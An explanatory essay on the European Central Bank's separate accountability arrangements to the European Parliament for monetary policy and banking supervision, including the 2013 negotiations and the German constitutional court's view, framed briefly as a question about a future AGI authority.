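# How the European Central Bank answers for banking supervision, and whether its two-track accountability would suit an AGI authority

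## The European Central Bank's two jobs and how it answers for monetary policy

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the European Union institution that sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. Since November 2014 it has also supervised the largest banks in those countries. Monetary policy mainly means setting interest rates, and sometimes buying bonds and other assets, to keep prices stable. Supervision means checking that individual banks hold enough capital and control their risks, and ordering changes where they do not. The Governing Council is the highest decision-making body for both jobs, but the ECB answers for them under different rules. For monetary policy, it reports to the European Parliament, attends hearings there and replies to letters. For supervision, it does the same, but the Parliament has further rights, including a veto over the choice of chief supervisor.

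An AGI authority is a proposed public body with power over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If it both regulated such systems and built or ran them, its powers would differ from each other at least as much as the ECB's powers over monetary policy and banking supervision do. Whether the ECB's two-track accountability would suit such a body depends on why the ECB has two tracks and how well each works.

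### Independence and accountability

Independence here means freedom from instructions by governments, parliaments or other bodies in using a given power. The ECB's independence is unusually strong. Under Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, neither the ECB nor any member of its decision-making bodies may seek or take instructions from EU institutions, national governments or anyone else. The governments and EU institutions also undertake not to try to influence those members. Article 282(3) extends this protection to the ECB's management of its own finances. A national parliament can usually rewrite its central bank's mandate by majority vote. As Maricut-Akbik points out in *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision*, rewriting the ECB's mandate would require a treaty change, and therefore the agreement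 of every member state.

The standard argument for central bank independence is that politicians seeking re-election have reason to favour measures with quick benefits, even if they cause inflation later, while a bank that takes no orders from them can look further ahead. Fromage and Ibrido (2018), in *The ‘Banking Dialogue’ as a model to improve parliamentary involvement*, set out this argument and then describe the drawback of independence. Interest rates create winners and losers, but when unelected officials set them, the choice between those groups tends to drop out of political debate and be treated as a technical matter for experts.

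Accountability is the usual answer to that difficulty. In a definition that goes back to the political scientist Mark Bovens, it is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and attach consequences. In the ECB's case, these four elements do not all occur together.

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy independently but must explain it to the European Parliament. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Europe, the ECB began buying assets on a large scale under its pandemic emergency purchase programme. No parliament or finance minister could order it to start, stop or resize the purchases. It still had to account for its monetary policy in its annual report to the Parliament, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to ask how the programme would operate, as Dreher, Hernborg and colleagues (2024) recount in *The ECB’s accountability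 to the European Parliament 2019-2024*. The Parliament could also pass judgment in a resolution.

The ECB lacks the fourth part of the definition, consequences. Fromage and Ibrido conclude that nothing immediate and binding can follow for a fully independent bank, however badly a hearing goes. They borrow from the legal scholar Fabian Amtenbrink a list of substitutes that overseers can use when they have no direct sanction, such as changing the law under which the body works or refusing its leaders a second term. Neither helps much with the ECB. The first requires treaty change, and the second cannot affect the Executive Board, the six people who run the bank from day to day, because they serve a single, non-renewable term of eight years. Only the Court of Justice can retire a member early, for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions of the job, and only if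 the Governing Council or the Executive Board applies for it. These rules are in the ECB's Statute, which the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2026) reprints. That leaves the ECB's reputation, which may suffer among citizens and markets if the bank explains itself poorly.

### The monetary track

The ECB answers for monetary policy and its other central banking tasks through a set of rules and practices that can be called the monetary track. The core legal provision is Article 284(3) of the treaty, which requires the ECB to send the Parliament, the Council (national ministers), the Commission and the European Council (heads of state or government) a yearly report on its activities and on monetary policy in the previous and current year. The article also allows the Parliament's relevant committees to hear the ECB's President and the other Executive Board members, at the Parliament's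 request or on the ECB's own initiative.

Each year, the ECB's Vice-President presents the report to the Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON). The committee's members then prepare a resolution, which the whole Parliament debates with the ECB's President present before voting on it. Since 2016 the ECB has published a written response to each resolution, as the Parliament had asked. Some of the Parliament's requests have an effect. In February 2023 it asked to hear more about the ECB's secondary objective, which is to support the EU's general economic policies as long as this does not harm price stability. Dreher and colleagues note that the ECB's report for 2023 then included a separate box on the subject. It is easier for the ECB to grant a request for more explanation than to change what it does.

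Hearings have a weaker legal basis than the report. The ECB's President appears before ECON four times a year, in sessions called the Monetary Dialogue, but according to Fromage and Ibrido, a request by the Parliament for a hearing does not bind the ECB. The Parliament set the number four in its own rules of procedure, which cannot bind the ECB either, but the bank has kept to it. In the negotiations that led to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the monetary union, the Parliament asked for only two regular appearances a year, plus extra ones in important circumstances, and failed to get them into the text.

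MEPs can also write to the President at any time, and both institutions publish the replies. If a reply misses its deadline, the MEP can ask the same question aloud at the next Monetary Dialogue. The ECB sent 175 replies during the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term. Dreher and colleagues report that it sent more in the previous term, with an exceptional rise in 2015 and 2016 that they attribute to the situation in Greece and the start of the ECB's large asset purchases. The number of replies therefore varies with events, so a lower count is poor evidence that MEPs are less interested.

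National parliaments have no role in this track. French politicians, including President Jacques Chirac, proposed giving them one early on, but the European Parliament rejected the idea. Fromage and Ibrido suspect it wanted to secure rights it had only just acquired.

The Parliament is at its weakest when the ECB's leaders are chosen. The European Council appoints the President, the Vice-President and the other four members of the Executive Board by qualified majority, on a recommendation from the Council, which must first consult the Parliament and the Governing Council. ECON questions the candidates informally. The Parliament can object to a candidate and ask for another, but the governments may go ahead with the appointment. The Parliament has no formal say over most of the people who set interest rates. These are the heads of the euro area's national central banks, who make up the Governing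 Council together with the Executive Board and, under the voting rules in the Statute, cast fifteen votes to the Board's six.

Most of this was a matter of custom for a quarter of a century, until the Parliament and the ECB set it down in an exchange of letters in June 2023. The Parliament approved the text on 1 June by 614 votes to 15, with 5 abstentions (Vanderhulst, 2023, *European Parliament and ECB formalise transparency and accountability practices*). The ECB's President, Christine Lagarde, signed it four days later, on the day of a Monetary Dialogue (Agence Europe, 2023, *MEPs debate inflation and greening of monetary institutes balance sheet*). The letters cover at least four public hearings a year with the President, extra hearings on specific subjects, written questions, the yearly resolution, and an annual visit by an ECON delegation to the ECB for informal talks. The ECB aims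 to deliver its opinion within three months when the EU is preparing a law in the ECB's field.

The letters promise effort more than they create duties. In the summary that the European Parliament published, the two sides "envisage" the quarterly hearings and "endeavour to maintain" the practice of written answers. The Parliament had wanted more. In a February 2021 resolution, which its Greens/EFA group later cited in arguing for stronger oversight, it called for a formal agreement that would "formalise and go beyond the existing accountability practices". The letters formalised those practices but gave the Parliament no new rights. The Parliament itself describes their aim as consolidating practices that had developed informally, and the covering letter to the European Parliament and ECB's *Arrangements in the form of an exchange of letters* (2023) places the arrangements within the ECB's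 existing treaty obligations. The signed text still has some value, because a future ECB President who wanted to skip a hearing would have to depart from it.

### What studies of the hearings found

Researchers who looked at the first fifteen years or so of the Monetary Dialogue were mostly unimpressed. A 2014 study by Grégory Claeys and colleagues, which Fromage and Ibrido summarise, found that the President largely repeated to ECON what he had already told journalists at his press conference. MEPs often asked about the economy in general and seldom about the ECB's own actions, although outside experts had briefed them before each session. According to another study that Fromage and Ibrido cite, the media ignore the hearings because they contain no news, which gives the ECB little incentive to save news for them.

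The evidence on responsiveness is more favourable, at least in a modest sense of the word. An early study, from 2004, rated the ECB highly responsive to the committee. In a survey of ECON's members published in 2014, 55 per cent thought that the Monetary Dialogue had made no difference to the management of the euro crisis, but the same percentage believed that the ECB took their views into account. These answers are compatible, because the ECB could consider members' views without changing its plans. Maricut-Akbik reviews this literature and finds agreement that MEPs' questions became more frequent and more relevant over time, but she still describes the record before 2014 as closer to a dialogue than to an intense holding to account.

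More recent figures come from ECB staff. Dreher and colleagues used a large language model to divide MEPs' interventions in the transcripts of 100 quarterly hearings, held between 1999 and 2024, into distinct questions and assign each question to one or more topics. In the 2019-2024 term, monetary policy, the economic situation and economic governance (the EU's budget rules, for instance) made up around 70 per cent of questions, a larger share than in earlier terms. Questions that touched on both monetary policy and the economic situation rose from 14 per cent of the total in the previous term to 33 per cent. The share on monetary policy peaked at around 40 per cent in June 2022, when the Governing Council signalled that it would raise interest rates to fight inflation.

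This partly answers the old complaint that MEPs talked about everything except the ECB's job. It does not show whether they oversee the ECB well, because a count by topic gives the same weight to a request for information as to a demand that the ECB defend a mistake, and the ECB did the counting itself. The format has at least become less comfortable for the President, because since June 2022 MEPs have been able to ask a follow-up question in the first round. Before then, a vague answer could end the matter.

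The same article includes an example of MEPs questioning the ECB about a specific, recent decision. In September 2022 the ECB chose a group of companies, including Amazon, to help build prototypes for a digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money. At one of ECON's regular sessions on the project a few weeks later, MEPs asked only about that choice. It was concrete and already public, and everyone there could form an opinion about it. Interest rate decisions are seldom so easy to question. Many supervisory decisions are as specific as the choice of companies, but they concern the confidential affairs of a particular bank.

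### How the ECB became a bank supervisor

Until 2014 each euro country supervised its own banks. The crisis that began in 2008 exposed the danger of combining national supervision with a shared currency. Governments rescued failing banks with public money, which added to public debt. Investors who doubted that a state could carry its debt then also doubted its banks, which relied on that state for help and often held its bonds. This weakened the banks and made further rescues more likely. Eventually some states themselves needed rescuing through a common EU scheme. The law that created the new supervisor calls this loop "negative, mutually reinforcing market trends".

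Breaking the loop seemed to require the euro countries to share the cost of saving banks. At a summit in June 2012, their leaders held out the prospect that the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, could put money directly into ailing banks. The condition was an effective single supervisor that involved the ECB, because countries that might pay for one another's banks did not want to depend on one another's inspectors. The supervisor was created, but Maricut-Akbik observes that direct support of this kind never materialised.

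A second argument concerned banks that operate across borders. National supervisors coordinated, but each saw only part of such a bank, and they could interpret the same rules differently. A single authority could look at the whole group.

Governments chose the ECB as banking supervisor largely because they could do so without amending the treaty. Article 127(6) already allowed the Council to give the ECB specific tasks in the prudential supervision of banks, which aims to keep them solvent and stable. The ECB also had expertise, and many national central banks already supervised banks alongside their monetary work. Some economists had misgivings, because a central bank's interest rate policy can conflict with its duties as a supervisor. On 15 October 2013, after consulting the Parliament, the Council adopted Regulation 1024/2013, known as the SSM Regulation, and the ECB took up its new tasks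 on 4 November 2014. A separate 2013 agreement between the Parliament and the ECB sets out in detail how the ECB answers for these tasks.

The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) is a system made up of the ECB and the national supervisors of the participating countries, not a separate institution. The ECB directly supervises the banks it classes as significant. The ECB's *List of supervised banks* lists 110 of them, down from 115 in December 2020, when they held almost 82 per cent of the euro area's banking assets. National supervisors supervise the smaller banks, and the ECB oversees that work indirectly.

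The new powers allow the ECB to grant or withdraw a bank's licence. It can order a bank to hold more capital than the general rules require, to give up risky activities or to stop paying dividends, and it can remove unsuitable managers. It can fine a bank up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, or up to twice the profit the bank made from a breach. Banks pay for their supervision through a yearly fee.

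The ECB is also independent in its work as a banking supervisor. Article 19 of the SSM Regulation forbids its supervisors to seek or take instructions, in wording very close to that of Article 130 of the treaty. Article 20 makes the ECB accountable to the Parliament and the Council for how it carries out the Regulation. Governments thus applied the same principle of independence to supervision as to monetary policy, but attached more extensive accountability requirements to it.

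### From a supervisory team to a binding decision

Suppose a large bank has lent heavily to one shaky industry and its capital looks thin for the risk. Its joint supervisory team will probably notice first. The ECB leads this team, which includes staff from the national supervisors and monitors the bank day to day. The team concludes that the bank should hold extra capital, and a proposal goes to the Supervisory Board.

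The Supervisory Board plans and prepares all of the ECB's supervisory work. It has a Chair, who is the chief supervisor; a Vice-Chair drawn from the ECB's Executive Board; four other ECB representatives; and one representative of the national supervisor in each participating country. Most decisions need only a simple majority, and the Chair's vote breaks a tie. The Board produces complete draft decisions, with reasons.

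Before the draft becomes final, the bank can see the supervisory file, apart from confidential material, and comment on the ECB's facts and legal arguments. The ECB may rely only on objections on which the bank has been able to comment. In an emergency that threatens the financial system, the ECB can take a provisional decision first and hear the bank afterwards.

The draft then goes to the Governing Council, the same body that sets interest rates. The decision counts as adopted and binds the bank unless the Council objects within a set period of at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. EU lawyers call this the non-objection procedure. If the Council objects, it must give written reasons, and the Regulation mentions monetary policy concerns in particular. The Council can only send the draft back, not rewrite it, according to *How decisions are taken* by Banco de España, Spain's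 central bank. The Supervisory Board then prepares a new draft, as the ECB's *Decision-making* page explains, and a mediation panel can step in if national supervisors disagree about the objection.

The ECB has delegated some decisions to officials below the Governing Council, provided the decisions meet fixed criteria. Those that do not meet the criteria follow the ordinary procedure. General rules about how the supervisory system works go directly to the Governing Council for an explicit decision.

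If our imaginary bank still disagrees, it has a month to ask the Administrative Board of Review, five outside experts whom the ECB appoints, to examine the decision. The Supervisory Board must consider their opinion but doesn't have to follow it. It then submits a new draft decision, which can be identical to the old one if it sees no reason to change it, and the draft goes through the same non-objection procedure. The bank can also go to the Court of Justice, whether or not it has asked for a review.

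This procedure is roundabout, probably because of the ECB's Statute, which has the rank of a treaty. Article 9.3 names two decision-making bodies, the Governing Council and the Executive Board. Article 12.1 makes the Governing Council responsible for taking the decisions that the system of central banks needs to do its work. Neither article mentions the Supervisory Board, because nobody had thought of it when governments wrote them. The SSM Regulation is ordinary EU law and ranks below the Statute, so it could create a body to prepare decisions but could not safely create a third body to take them. Non-objection avoids this problem because the Supervisory Board prepares the decisions and the Governing Council gives them legal authority by not objecting.

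The Regulation's preamble supports this reading. It says the Supervisory Board should be an essential body "with full respect to the institutional and voting arrangements set by the Treaties". It also cites the European Commission's 2012 suggestion that amending Article 127(6) could remove some of the legal constraints on the design, including limits on how far the ECB can separate its two kinds of decision. Because of the same constraints, countries that join the SSM without adopting the euro have a seat on the Supervisory Board, which drafts supervisory decisions, but none on the Governing Council.

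The arrangement also has an odd effect on accountability, because the person who answers to the European Parliament for supervisory decisions has no vote in the Governing Council, which formally adopts them. Under the Regulation, that person is the Chair of the Supervisory Board, who cannot be a member of the Governing Council. The Chair is still a sensible choice of witness, since they lead the body that discusses each case and settles the text.

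## Why bank supervision came with stronger parliamentary oversight

The ECB is more accountable to the European Parliament for supervision than for monetary policy on every point in the table below except the number of regular hearings. The supervisory column follows the SSM Regulation and the *Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank* (2013). In the monetary column, the reply time and the entry on national parliaments come from *Democratic Accountability in the Banking Union*, by the legal scholar Diane Fromage.

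| | Monetary track | Supervisory track |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 284(3) of the treaty; 2023 letters | Article 20 of the SSM Regulation; 2013 agreement |
| Choice of leaders | Parliament gives an opinion | Parliament must approve the Chair and Vice-Chair |
| Hearings | Four a year with the President, by custom | Two a year with the Chair, plus extra sessions |
| Reply times | Six weeks | Five weeks |
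| Records | None for Parliament; meetings are confidential | Record of proceedings goes to ECON |
| Closed meetings | No formal right; informal talks on a yearly visit | Confidential talks with ECON's Chair and Vice-Chairs |
| Investigations | No specific duty to help | Duty to cooperate with Parliament |
| National parliaments | No formal role | Receive reports, ask questions, invite the Chair |

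The monetary track has no real counterpart to the veto over appointments, the record, the closed meetings or the duty to help with investigations. These gaps matter much more than a week's difference in reply times. Fromage gives two reasons for the difference: the ECB is more independent in monetary policy than in supervision, and expectations of accountability have risen over the past twenty years. The second reason would apply to any public body that governments set up in 2013 rather than 1992, whether or not it dealt with banks. The first does not explain why a supervisor should have less protection from politicians than a central banker.

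### What is different about supervising banks

The ECB's main task in monetary policy can be checked against a number. In September 2013 the bank's President, Mario Draghi, told ECON that annual inflation had fallen to 1.3 per cent (Draghi 2013, *Hearing at the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*). The ECB was then aiming for just under 2 per cent, so members could see that it was missing its aim, whatever they thought of the reasons.

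Supervision has no such number. Under the 2013 agreement, the ECB is to contribute to the safety of banks and the stability of the financial system, using its powers in the "most effective and proportionate way". A year without a bank failure may mean that supervision was good, that the economy was healthy or that nobody has found the problems yet. Fromage suggests that MEPs came to ask fewer questions about supervision because no new banking crisis had occurred and the ECB therefore seemed to be doing its job. Many MEPs probably did reason that way, but the absence of a crisis is a poor test, since banks can look sound until shortly before they fail. If outsiders cannot judge a supervisor by its results, they have more reason to ask how it reached its decisions and who leads it.

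This contrast is easy to overstate. Statisticians can measure inflation, but they cannot easily measure how much of it the ECB causes, and some monetary measures have effects that an inflation figure does not capture. At the same hearing Draghi defended a plan to buy the government bonds of countries in difficulty, which he credited with preventing "destructive scenarios", a claim nobody could check against the inflation rate. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, called the monetary mandate itself "far-reaching and difficult to delineate" in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019). The lack of a clear target is a good reason to look closely at how supervisors reason, and also to look more closely at bond purchases than the monetary track allows.

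A supervisory decision also usually binds one named bank, and may close it, whereas an interest rate applies across the euro area. If the supervisor is too lenient and a bank fails, taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue. In its summary of the SSM Regulation, the European Parliament gives the possible effects on public finances, banks, customers and employees as the reason for involving national parliaments.

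However, a bank that thinks the ECB has treated it unfairly has better remedies than a parliamentary committee. It can ask for an internal review or go to court, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the EU's courts offer extensive protection in practice. MEPs could do little for the bank, because professional secrecy law generally lets supervisors share confidential information only in a form that does not identify individual banks.

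But lawsuits by banks mostly guard against supervisors who are too strict, since no bank sues over lenient treatment. Governments and EU institutions can ask the Court of Justice to rule that the ECB wrongly failed to act against a bank, but only where the ECB had a duty to take a decision. A supervisor who waits too long while using lawful discretion may break no rule. The people who would lose money from that delay are not parties to any case, so Parliament's questions are more useful to them than to the bank. Monetary policy can also cost taxpayers money, for example when a central bank loses money on bonds and has less profit to pass on to governments. But those losses do not come from a decision about one institution, and the central bank can discuss them in public without breaching confidentiality.

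Another argument for stronger oversight is that, as Fromage explains, the ECB mostly applies rules that others have made when it supervises banks. In monetary policy, by contrast, it decides how to pursue the objective set by the treaty. The EU's legislators pass the banking laws, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, drafts detailed standards, which the European Commission then adopts. Where EU law takes the form of directives, the ECB applies the national laws that put them into effect. Legislators therefore need to know how their rules work in practice, and they can change the ones that work badly.

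Fromage adds that applying rules and making them are not fully separate, since the ECB adopts some rules of its own. Under the 2013 agreement, the ECB therefore sends ECON its draft rules before public consultation on them begins. A more serious objection is that Parliament, which legislates jointly with the Council on most banking rules, has only a consultative role in the SSM Regulation, which sets the ECB's supervisory powers and duties. The Council can amend that Regulation only by unanimity. If the ECB should answer to whoever can change its powers, it should answer mainly to the governments in the Council.

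The ECB formally answers to the Council as well as to Parliament, but the ministers who hear the Chair and put questions are those of the Eurogroup, an informal gathering of euro area finance ministers. Fromage finds this unsatisfactory. She accepts that the Eurogroup was easier to adapt to countries that join the SSM without using the euro, but points out that it works under looser transparency rules than the Council, which suits the governments. The argument from law-making therefore supports oversight by legislators in general better than it supports the particular division the EU chose.

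The last argument is that national parliaments lost some oversight of banking supervision. Before 2014, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, worked under the Federal Ministry of Finance, which could review the legality and substance of its decisions. The Bundestag, the German parliament, could hold the minister to account. Now no minister may give BaFin instructions on the tasks it carries out within the SSM. The European Parliament and European Central Bank agreed that "appropriate accountability requirements" should balance any transfer of supervisory powers to the EU. According to BTA's *Banking Union Still Awaits Final Pillar as EU Pushes Deeper Integration*, the European Parliament's negotiators said the transfer was "not a blank cheque".

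Countries also gave up monetary policy, and received much less in return. The difference makes sense for Germany, because its central bank, the Bundesbank, was already independent, so the Bundestag had little control over interest rates to lose. But by the same reasoning, the argument is weaker for countries where an independent central bank already supervised the banks, because ministers there had less control to give up than German ministers did. A hearing in Brussels also gives nothing back to the Bundestag, which is probably why the SSM Regulation grants national parliaments rights of their own, such as putting written questions to the ECB and inviting the Chair to discuss banks in their country.

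### Discretion and protection from politics

The EU arguably has its two tracks the wrong way round. Bank supervisors work within detailed rules and must be ready to defend each decision in court. Central bankers face far fewer legal limits when they set interest rates or decide how many bonds to buy. If more discretion calls for more oversight, monetary policy should be overseen more strictly than bank supervision.

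Part of the answer is that supervisors have more discretion than this suggests. The Bundesverfassungsgericht describes it as "broad – albeit not unlimited", citing the ECB's powers to order a bank to hold additional capital and to leave a bank large enough for direct ECB supervision with its national supervisor because of "particular circumstances". Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German public development bank, litigated the meaning of that phrase up to the Court of Justice, which held in May 2019 that the ECB alone may determine what it covers, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's press release, *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union does not ...* (2019). *Case for Intraexecutive Accountability in the Banking Union*, a book chapter, also surveys the extent of the SSM's discretionary powers and treats the decisions made with them as politically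 salient.

Supervisors probably have less discretion than monetary policymakers, and none of this shows otherwise. The argument from discretion is a reasonable criticism of the monetary track but a weaker one of the supervisory track, because it gives no reason to think that supervisors face more oversight than their discretion warrants. How much oversight a body needs also depends on the harm politicians could do if they had too much influence over it, and supervisors have a strong claim to protection from that influence.

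Suppose a large bank needs to raise capital in the year before an election. Doing so may force it to cut lending, and local firms will complain. A minister would have a strong incentive to ask the supervisor to wait, since somebody else might be minister if the bank failed three years later. The same problem, in which the benefits come early and the harm comes late, justifies independence in setting interest rates. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that independence helps the ECB to supervise effectively and protects it from undue political influence and from interference by the industry. EUbusiness' *Legislative package for banking supervision in the Eurozone* (2013), an explainer from the day of Parliament's vote, says the ECB was chosen partly because it would be less prone to protect national interests.

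Close scrutiny could also inhibit the supervisors' discussions. During the 2013 negotiations, Draghi stressed that central bankers need confidentiality to judge independently, according to Gulf Times' *EU parliament threatens to delay ECB bank supervision*. A Supervisory Board member may well say less if they expect politicians to read who argued for closing a bank, especially if the bank is from that member's own country.

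These are reasons to be careful about how Parliament oversees supervision, but they do not rule out oversight. No instrument in the table allows MEPs to tell the ECB what to do about a bank. Most are used after the ECB has made a decision, and Parliament approves the Chair before the Chair has made any. Parliamentary attention may even help counter interference by the industry, because supervisors deal with banks every week and hear much less often from the people who would pay for a failure.

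It is less clear that the ECB is less independent as a supervisor. Fromage holds that it is, citing a 2022 speech by Kerstin af Jochnick, a member of the Supervisory Board. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that the treaty's ban on instructions also covers the ECB's supervisory tasks, and that the SSM Regulation merely emphasises this.

The German judges did see a difference in what justifies that independence. Germany's constitution expressly allows the transfer of central banking powers to an independent ECB committed to stable prices. The court read this permission narrowly and held that it does not automatically extend to other areas. If governments give the ECB further tasks, they must add safeguards that limit the loss of democratic control to what is absolutely necessary. This is probably the best form of the principled argument, because it holds even if supervisors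 are as free from instructions as central bankers. Supervisors would still owe more accountability, because the case for their independence is weaker.

### How Parliament used its vote on a second law

The principled arguments, though available to everyone in 2012, do not explain why Parliament received such strong oversight powers. Its formal position was weak. The opening lines of the SSM Regulation, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013), refer to a "special legislative procedure" and the "opinion" of Parliament. The Council had to ask for that opinion but did not have to follow it.

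However, the Regulation was one half of a package. The other half, *Regulation 2013/1022* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2013), amended the law that governs the EBA. Its legal basis was Article 114 of the treaty, under which Parliament and the Council legislate together, so it could not pass without Parliament's consent.

The governments could not easily have passed the SSM Regulation and left the EBA amendments for later. The countries in the SSM might have voted as a bloc on the EBA's board, so the amendments changed the voting rules to keep them from unduly dominating it, as Private Banker International reported. Countries that meant to stay outside the SSM had an interest in this protection, and they could veto the SSM Regulation because the Council had to adopt it unanimously.

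Parliament used this position first with the governments and then with the ECB. The June 2012 summit had asked the Commission for proposals, according to *Statement by President Barroso and Commissioner Barnier*. Finance ministers agreed on their position on 13 December. Parliament and the Council then negotiated through January and February and reached a deal on 19 March 2013. The Council of the European Union's *Bank supervision* (2013) describes the result as a single compromise covering both regulations.

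That compromise kept the balance that ministers had struck between countries inside and outside the SSM. It also gave Parliament more transparency, a right of inquiry and a greater role in appointing the Chair and Vice-Chair. The Irish government, which had helped to broker the deal, mentioned the stronger accountability and the role in appointments when it announced the agreement on its news service, MerrionStreet.ie. The Socialists and Democrats, one of Parliament's larger groups, said that the package offered better accountability than the Commission's original proposal. Their praise is unsurprising because they had helped to negotiate the package, but it suggests that the Commission had offered less.

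Several of the rights in the table therefore came from the governments in March, not from the ECB in September. The Regulation required Parliament and the ECB to agree on practical arrangements for access to information, investigations and the choice of the Chair, but it did not specify how much information the ECB had to provide. If Parliament had voted for the package immediately, it would have had to negotiate those arrangements with no vote left to withhold.

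In the European Parliament's debate on 21 May 2013, Sharon Bowles, who chaired ECON, said there would be "no vote without a final agreement with the ECB", according to Agence Europe's *EP talks about bank surveillance, leaving final vote until later* (2013). Another MEP, Sylvie Goulard, complained that Parliament still had no official guarantee that the ECB would keep its monetary and supervisory work separate.

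The next day Parliament approved the content of the changes but put off the final vote at the request of Sven Giegold, the German Green responsible for the EBA file. Marianne Thyssen was responsible for the ECB file, and Giegold argued for the delay by calling his own report "the lever to remain in control over Marianne Thyssen's report", according to the Swedish-language edition of the plenary record, the European Parliament's *Europeiska bankmyndigheten och tillsynen över kreditinstitut* (2013). His group's press release, Greens/EFA's *EU banking union*, called for "much more constructive engagement from the ECB".

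The delay in May did Parliament little harm, because the Council could not have acted yet. The Council needed a unanimous vote, and Germany could not agree until the Bundestag had given its approval. By September, Parliament itself was causing the delay.

Parliament's negotiators had worked through the summer break and still disagreed with the ECB about how much MEPs could learn of the Supervisory Board's discussions. According to a discussion paper that Reuters obtained and Gulf Times reported on, Parliament wanted detailed minutes, while the ECB offered "summaries" because it feared that sensitive information would become public. Parliament also wanted further concessions on the appointment of the Chair and Vice-Chair, according to Central Banking's *ECB reaches agreement with European Parliament over SSM minutes*.

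The final vote was due on Tuesday 10 September, but Parliament moved it to Thursday. Giegold told Reuters that the vote could be delayed further if the result of the talks was unsatisfactory. Agence Europe's *Single supervision* (2013) reported that an unnamed source in Parliament said the ECB had to make the next move, while the ECB was still reluctant and pointed to its independence. Draghi cancelled a trip to Strasbourg and negotiated with Parliament's President, Martin Schulz, by telephone.

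The two sides settled that evening. The ECB accepted the demand for "a comprehensive and meaningful record of proceedings", a spokesman for the Liberal group said in Agence Europe's *EP-ECB cooperation and information exchange agreement* (2013). On Thursday Schulz told the plenary that he and Draghi had negotiated five times in a week. He then read out a joint declaration supporting the draft agreement and said both sides would sign the declaration as soon as Parliament had adopted the two reports (European Parliament, *Euroopan pankkiviranomainen ja luottolaitosten vakavaraisuusvalvonta*, 2013, Finnish-language edition of the record). Parliament adopted them, and the ECB (2013) announced the same day that the two presidents had signed. The formal agreement followed on 6 November.

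The ECB made other concessions to Parliament besides the record. If the Governing Council objects to a draft supervisory decision, the ECB's President must explain why to ECON's Chair. ECON sees the shortlist for Chair of the Supervisory Board before the ECB proposes a candidate. The ECB must also help with Parliament's investigations on the same terms as a formal committee of inquiry. In return, the ECB got strict rules on secrecy. On Parliament's side, only ECON's Chair and Vice-Chairs, with a few staff, may attend the confidential meetings, and Parliament needs the ECB's consent before it shows protected documents to anyone else.

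The two sides compromised on the main point of dispute. A record that "enables an understanding of the discussions" is more than a summary needs to be but less than detailed minutes, and the wording left much to later practice. At the time, Greens/EFA's *EU banking supervision* listed it among the gains as "the most important information from the minutes", while EUbusiness wrote of "summaries of discussions", which was close to the ECB's original offer.

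Most of the detail about the bargaining comes from MEPs, who had an interest in looking tough a few months before the European elections of May 2014. Draghi spoke only of "intense interaction" when he next appeared before ECON. But documents also support the main claim. The plenary record from May shows the plan, the leaked paper shows what the ECB was offering just before the deadline, and the agreement shows what it accepted. The ECB also had a practical reason to settle, because it would take over supervision a year after the Regulation entered into force and every delay pushed that date back. Parliament's threat was limited because most MEPs wanted the banking union and would have been reluctant to explain why they had blocked it.

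### The German constitutional court's view

On 30 July 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints that the country should never have taken part in the banking union. People often cite the judgment for the idea that accountability makes up for independence. The court's press release supports that reading, since it lists the ECB's duties to report to EU institutions and national parliaments among the safeguards that compensate for reduced democratic control.

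Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the ECB's independence as a supervisor "in clear conflict" with the principle that public authority comes from the people. The ECB's existing, large monetary mandate added to the judges' concern. They still considered the arrangement acceptable because access to the courts and the ECB's duties to EU institutions and national parliaments compensate for what they called "drops in influence".

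A few paragraphs later, the court wrote that the duties to EU institutions "cannot compensate for the drops in influence" caused by the transfer of supervision. Taken alone, this contradicts the earlier passage. The court most likely meant that the safeguards compensate together, while reports and hearings in Brussels would not be enough by themselves. It went on to explain that the duties to EU institutions allow the responsible institutions to assess what the ECB does, take it to court if necessary, and change or even abolish the SSM if it works badly. The court concluded that the EU's legislators therefore keep the final say.

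On this view, a hearing is valuable mainly because somebody can act on what they learn. The court therefore seems somewhat too confident in the final say. The European Parliament gets most of the information, but it cannot amend the SSM Regulation, and a single government can prevent the Council from doing so. The judges relied on a more roundabout route for the Bundestag. It can question the ECB directly, which they considered a "minimum of accountability", and use its rights to information from the German government, which votes in the Council.

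The court also applied a low standard. It asked only whether the banking union violated the core of democracy that Germany's constitution puts beyond amendment, not whether the accountability rules were good or could have been better. The judgment gives solid support to the claim that independent supervision needs something to compensate for that independence, but much less to the claim that parliamentary hearings and reports are sufficient.

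### Principle or bargaining

Both explanations fit what happened in 2013, but other occasions when Parliament sought more oversight help distinguish them. On monetary policy, it failed to get regular hearings written into the Maastricht Treaty and gained no new rights from the 2023 exchange of letters. It had no vote to withhold either time. It did legislate jointly with the Council on the Single Resolution Board, the agency that deals with failing banks, and the resulting oversight was close to the SSM model. Fromage describes hearings, confidential talks, cooperation with investigations and a record of every meeting within six weeks.

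Parliament, then, gained strong oversight only where it had legislative power. But the cases where it failed were also the monetary ones, where the argument for keeping politicians at a distance is stronger, so we cannot tell from these cases whether legislative power or the type of policy explains the difference. To find out, we would need a central bank whose monetary mandate depended on Parliament's vote, or a bank supervisor that governments had created without needing Parliament's approval.

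The EBA's history suggests that legislative power was not enough either. Parliament helped write the EBA's founding law in 2010, but according to Fromage, the original text contained little more than a statement that the agency was accountable to Parliament and the Council. A 2019 reform added a hearing at least once a year on request, a five-week deadline for written answers, confidential talks and cooperation with investigations. Parliament had a vote both times, so something else must have changed in between. Fromage's point about rising expectations fits well here, and the 2013 arrangements probably helped raise them by giving later negotiators a model to copy.

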